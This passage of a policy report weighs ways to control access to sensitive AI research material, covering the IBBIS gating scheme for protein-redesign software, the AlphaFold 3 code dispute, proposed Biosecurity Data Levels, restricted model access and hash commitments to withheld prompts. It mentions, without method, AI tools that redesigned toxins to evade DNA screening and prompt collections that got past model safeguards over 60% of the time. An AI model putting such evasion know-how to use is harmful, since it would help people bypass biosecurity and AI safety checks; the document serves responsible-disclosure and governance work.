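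Promises of full publication are unreliable too. Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers, in which 9% pledged to make all their data public and 3% did so. Journals rarely check. Even a legal duty may have little effect without enforcement. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* notes that many sponsors of US clinical trials still ignore a 2007 law requiring them to report their results.

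No similar count seems to exist for prompts. Prompts should be easier to send than medical data because they are short text files that rarely contain patient information. But someone who withheld a prompt for safety reasons also has to decide whether the stranger requesting it is trustworthy, and if they are unsure, the easiest response is to ignore the email.

A developer can make an offer to share the prompts more dependable with little effort. In the paper, the developer can give a laboratory's shared address instead of a student's, state who qualifies, and set a deadline for replies. A second person should also hold a copy of the prompts in case the person who has them changes jobs.

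### The IBBIS scheme

Authors who don't want to judge requests themselves can have someone else do it. The most developed example involves software for designing proteins. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that this screening missed them. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page about the work, the team tested the weakness with four DNA companies and developed patches that greatly improved detection.

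The team treated the discovery much like a software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, describes ten months of confidential work with outside partners. After that, the team delayed publication until the patches were widely in use. Government agencies and biosecurity groups then disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted everything released so that the work could be reproduced, while others urged restraint.

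The compromise was to put the sensitive material in the care of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. It works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application.
3. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
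4. IBBIS provides the material. The team sorted it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

The code is in the most restricted tier, the opposite of a code-only release. This makes sense if the code would save an attacker the most work. The developers of a hacking agent may decide differently, because their scaffold may be 91 lines long and most of their effort may have gone into the prompt.

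Unlike most offers to share material on request, the scheme also covers what happens later. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, though Microsoft doesn't say how anyone will measure that. Another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently, so access doesn't depend on the authors replying to requests.

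IBBIS isn't entirely independent of the research it controls access to. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS as a contributor. Her involvement means that IBBIS understands the material, but a critic who wants to test the paper's claims has to apply to an organisation with a stake in them. The confidentiality agreement could also make it hard for that critic to publish evidence of a flaw. Microsoft's account gives no figures for applications, approvals or waiting times, which would show how well the scheme serves outsiders.

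### Gated prompt collections

Access controls are rare for the collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen such collections, the largest with 12,662 prompts. All were fully open from their first release. None had a documented policy for removing material on request, although some contained working malware or wording that got past models' safeguards more than 60% of the time.

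Young and Moody recommend that developers consider restricting access to the most dangerous collections and name someone to handle removal requests. They disclose an interest, since their example of a gated collection is their own *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. All four of its sources are among the thirteen open collections.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* describes a plan to give its prompts to "bona fide researchers" for work such as measuring refusals or training safer models. If someone who wrote an original prompt objects, the maintainers promise to reply within five working days and remove the text within thirty. According to the paper, anyone can rebuild a smaller companion set from its openly available source with the labels, which will be public. The same method would probably recover much of the restricted set too.

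Removing a prompt from one collection doesn't remove copies elsewhere. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes the same point about infectious disease data. It concludes that controls should apply to new data, because withdrawing data that is already public is unlikely to work. A developer who wants to control access to prompts therefore needs the controls in place when the prompts are first released.

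### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

Controlled access can also protect a business, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company restricts access for that reason or to limit misuse. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper in Nature on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and how they interact with other molecules. The company released no code, and researchers could use the model only through a website that limited them to ten predictions a day.

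Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that one of them had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. (Coscientist's reviewers could at least use the full system.) The website also couldn't make predictions for new drug-like molecules, so nobody outside DeepMind could test one of the paper's central claims. DeepMind had published pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English, but the scientists expected that turning it into working software would take months.

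The daily limit of 10 structures alone ruled out a thorough check, because testing the model on 1,000 would have taken 100 days. Such limits hinder honest testing as much as they hinder copying a model's abilities in bulk.

DeepMind's stated reason was commercial, to protect the drug discovery work of its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who works on protein engineering, noted in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* (2024) that Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to give biosecurity as a reason, although DeepMind had never explicitly done so. This is a good argument for stating the reason for a restriction at release. A safety concern can pass or turn out to be mistaken, but readers can't debate whether it has if the reason changes depending on who is explaining it.

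Johnson preferred DeepMind's 2023 approach to AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases. The company published the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. He compared this to handing over a recipe instead of a cake, since other scientists could rebuild the model with enough time and money. Releasing an AI tool's code without its prompts is similar, but prompts are usually much cheaper to recreate than the missing parts of AlphaMissense.

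By late May, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter, and DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had promised a version for academic use within six months. The dispute ended in November 2024, when the company published the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights, the hardest part to replace, to academics who applied for them. People without an academic post still had to rely on the website, which companies couldn't use for commercial work.

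### Biosecurity Data Levels

IBBIS guards the files of one project, and DeepMind set its own terms. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose general rules for a whole class of material, the data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. They sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
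|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of each use |
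| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

The proposal assumes that a model can't easily learn what its training data leaves out. Some early evidence supports this. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on the missing kind of data, its predictions improved. Leaving the data out of an open model therefore guards against misuse only while would-be misusers can't get the data themselves.

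Bloomfield and colleagues argue for controlling data partly because it takes money and expertise to produce, which is less true of most prompts.

The proposal's rules for the people who run the controls carry over to prompts more easily. They require clear definitions, a neutral decision-maker, a guaranteed response time and a right of appeal. These requirements come from experience with the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data and researchers can rarely appeal. The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, and policymakers would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

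Data at levels 3 and 4 would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved researchers run their own code. Staff check the results before researchers can take them out. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records in England and the US. The systems are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund one so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

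A developer could protect prompts in the same way. Visitors would bring their own test tasks, run the complete tool on the developer's server and take away the scores. Staff would first have to remove the prompts from any logs. Visitors could find out whether the tool works, but they couldn't check the prompts for hidden hints unless the developer let them read the prompts on the server.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest marking each copy of a dataset so that officials can trace a leak to its source. This is harder with prompts because small changes in wording can alter a model's results. If a developer marked each copy by varying its wording slightly, no two recipients would be repeating quite the same experiment.

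### Restricting the model

Data controls apply before anyone trains a model, while access controls can also apply to the finished model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two as complementary. Drawing on interviews with more than 20 experts, Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter access for riskier tools, balanced against researchers' need for equitable access. NTI, which published the framework, adds that controlling access makes it harder to avoid or remove a tool's other safeguards.

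A provider can apply stricter limits to some requests than to others. Biohub, a research organisation, runs a platform of AI models for biology, and users need special permission only to work with restricted keywords or sequences. The review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, but users can do other work on the platform in the meantime.

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Mythos, the model it had withheld from public release, for defensive cybersecurity work. Members of such a scheme get a head start on fixing their software, while organisations outside it may have the same flaws without that help.

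Controlling access to the model can matter more than withholding a prompt. Access controls apply to every scaffold and prompt used with the model, including the hacking agents that are already public. The provider of a hosted model can also monitor its use and close accounts, whereas a developer can't retract a published prompt. Finally, a person with a capable model can ask it to help write the missing prompt, but even an excellent prompt may achieve little with a weak model, as Coscientist's tests with GPT-3.5 suggested.

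The cost model shows how the two controls interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imaginary hacking agent works well only with a restricted model. With the best downloadable model, a casual misuser would need 200 hours if the prompts were public and 240 if they weren't. Both figures are far above the misuser's 5-hour budget, so publishing the prompts does no harm yet. Later, someone releases a downloadable model as good as the restricted one. Misuse now takes 2 hours with the prompts and 4 without them, because the new model helps to write substitutes. Withholding the prompts no longer stops this person either. In this example, withholding them would matter only if there were an intermediate period when downloadable models were good enough to run the tool but not to replace its prompts.

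Restricting a model also prevents many more beneficial uses than withholding a prompt does. A hacking prompt has one use, but a general model that finds software flaws may also be the best one available for writing ordinary code or studying proteins, and people without access can't use it for any of these. The protection is temporary too, since it weakens once a comparable model has public weights.

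### Proving later which prompts were used

A developer who withholds prompts may publish them later, and readers will then want to know that they are the original ones. The developer can let readers check this by publishing a cryptographic commitment beforehand. This is a short string calculated from the prompt that reveals nothing useful about the text but will match only that text.

The calculation uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. For the clinic-letter program, the developer would run this:

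```python
import hashlib, secrets

template = open("letter_summary.txt", "rb").read()
salt = secrets.token_bytes(32)
open("salt.bin", "wb").write(salt)
print(hashlib.sha256(salt + template).hexdigest())
```

The developer prints the resulting string in the paper and keeps the template and `salt.bin` private. To open the commitment later, they publish both files. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with the string in the paper.

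The salt is a random value that stops people from testing guesses. Without it, someone who suspected that a prompt was "Rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 100" could hash that sentence and check whether the hash matched. With 32 random bytes in front of the prompt, they would have to guess those bytes too.

A dishonest developer might try to prepare two different templates with the same hash, then reveal whichever looked better. With publicly known methods, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years on a computer making a billion billion attempts per second. It would be easier to publish hashes of many templates in different places and later reveal only a convenient one, so readers should accept only the hash in the paper.

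A commitment proves that the developer had the exact text of the prompts when the paper came out, but not that the tool used them in the experiments. Grok's published prompts, for instance, differed from the instructions its code was sending. The developer can reduce this problem by having the scaffold log every prompt it sends and committing to that log as well. A reviewer with confidential access could then check whether the log fits the reported results.

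*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of security weaknesses in language-model systems, sets out two levels of access. The public gets the scoring rules and prompts with the risky details removed. Journal reviewers and the affected AI companies can get the full transcripts in confidence, along with a commitment that lets an auditor confirm that everyone received the same files. Schwarz offers the commitment only to reviewers and companies, but printing it in the paper would reveal no more and would let any reader check the files if they became public.

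Committing to each file separately is more useful than making one commitment for everything, because the developer of the letter program could then publish `safety_rules.txt` at once and `letter_task.txt` later, and readers could verify each when it appeared. Readers can't verify the files if the developer loses the salt or never opens the commitment, so it's sensible to leave a sealed copy with a journal or university library and set a date for opening it.

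### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares these arrangements with a code-only release. Most entries are judgements, because only release on request has been measured, and only for medical data.

| Arrangement | Misuse deterred | Reproducibility | Fairness to outsiders | Running cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-only release | Novices who won't write prompts | Only with substitute prompts | Equal, since nobody gets them | None | Developer can publish the prompts later but can't recall the code |
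| Release on request | Novices, and people who won't give a name | Good if the authors reply, which they often don't | Depends on the authors' judgement | Low | Authors can stop sending copies but can't recall them |
| Gate run by an outside body | The same people, and applicants who fail the review | Good for approved researchers | Poor for people without an institution | Staff, reviewers and storage | As above, with a contract against sharing |
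| Complete tool on a secure server | People without an account | Results can be repeated, but users may not see the prompts | Depends on approval and daily limits | High | Owner can end access at any time |
| Restricted model | Misuse with any scaffold, until a similar model is public | Good for approved researchers | Poor, since outsiders lose a general tool | High | Provider can widen or end access |

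Developers can combine any of these forms of controlled access with a commitment to release the prompts later. The commitment does not deter misuse, but it takes almost no effort and makes the later release more believable.

The main advantage of a gate over a code-only release is that it can separate people by who they are. In the cost model, withholding the prompts turned away 300 students and hobbyists along with 1,000 casual misusers, because both groups would have needed 40 hours to replace the prompts. If applying for the prompts takes 4 hours instead, a student needs 6 hours in total, within their budget of 10. A casual misuser would exceed their budget of 5 hours even if they fooled the reviewers. But hobbyists may still be excluded. IBBIS asks for an affiliation, and many capable security researchers don't have one.

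Controlled access adds little protection against skilled criminals when the prompts are easy to replace. Such criminals could write their own prompts in 15 hours, so few would bother to invent a university post and wait a month for a decision.

An arrangement as elaborate as the IBBIS scheme is therefore hard to justify for most prompts. An endowment and an expert committee are reasonable for software that helps people get toxins past DNA screening. For a phishing template or an ordinary hacking agent's prompt, a developer could get most of the benefit from a monitored email address, a published commitment and a date for reconsidering the decision.
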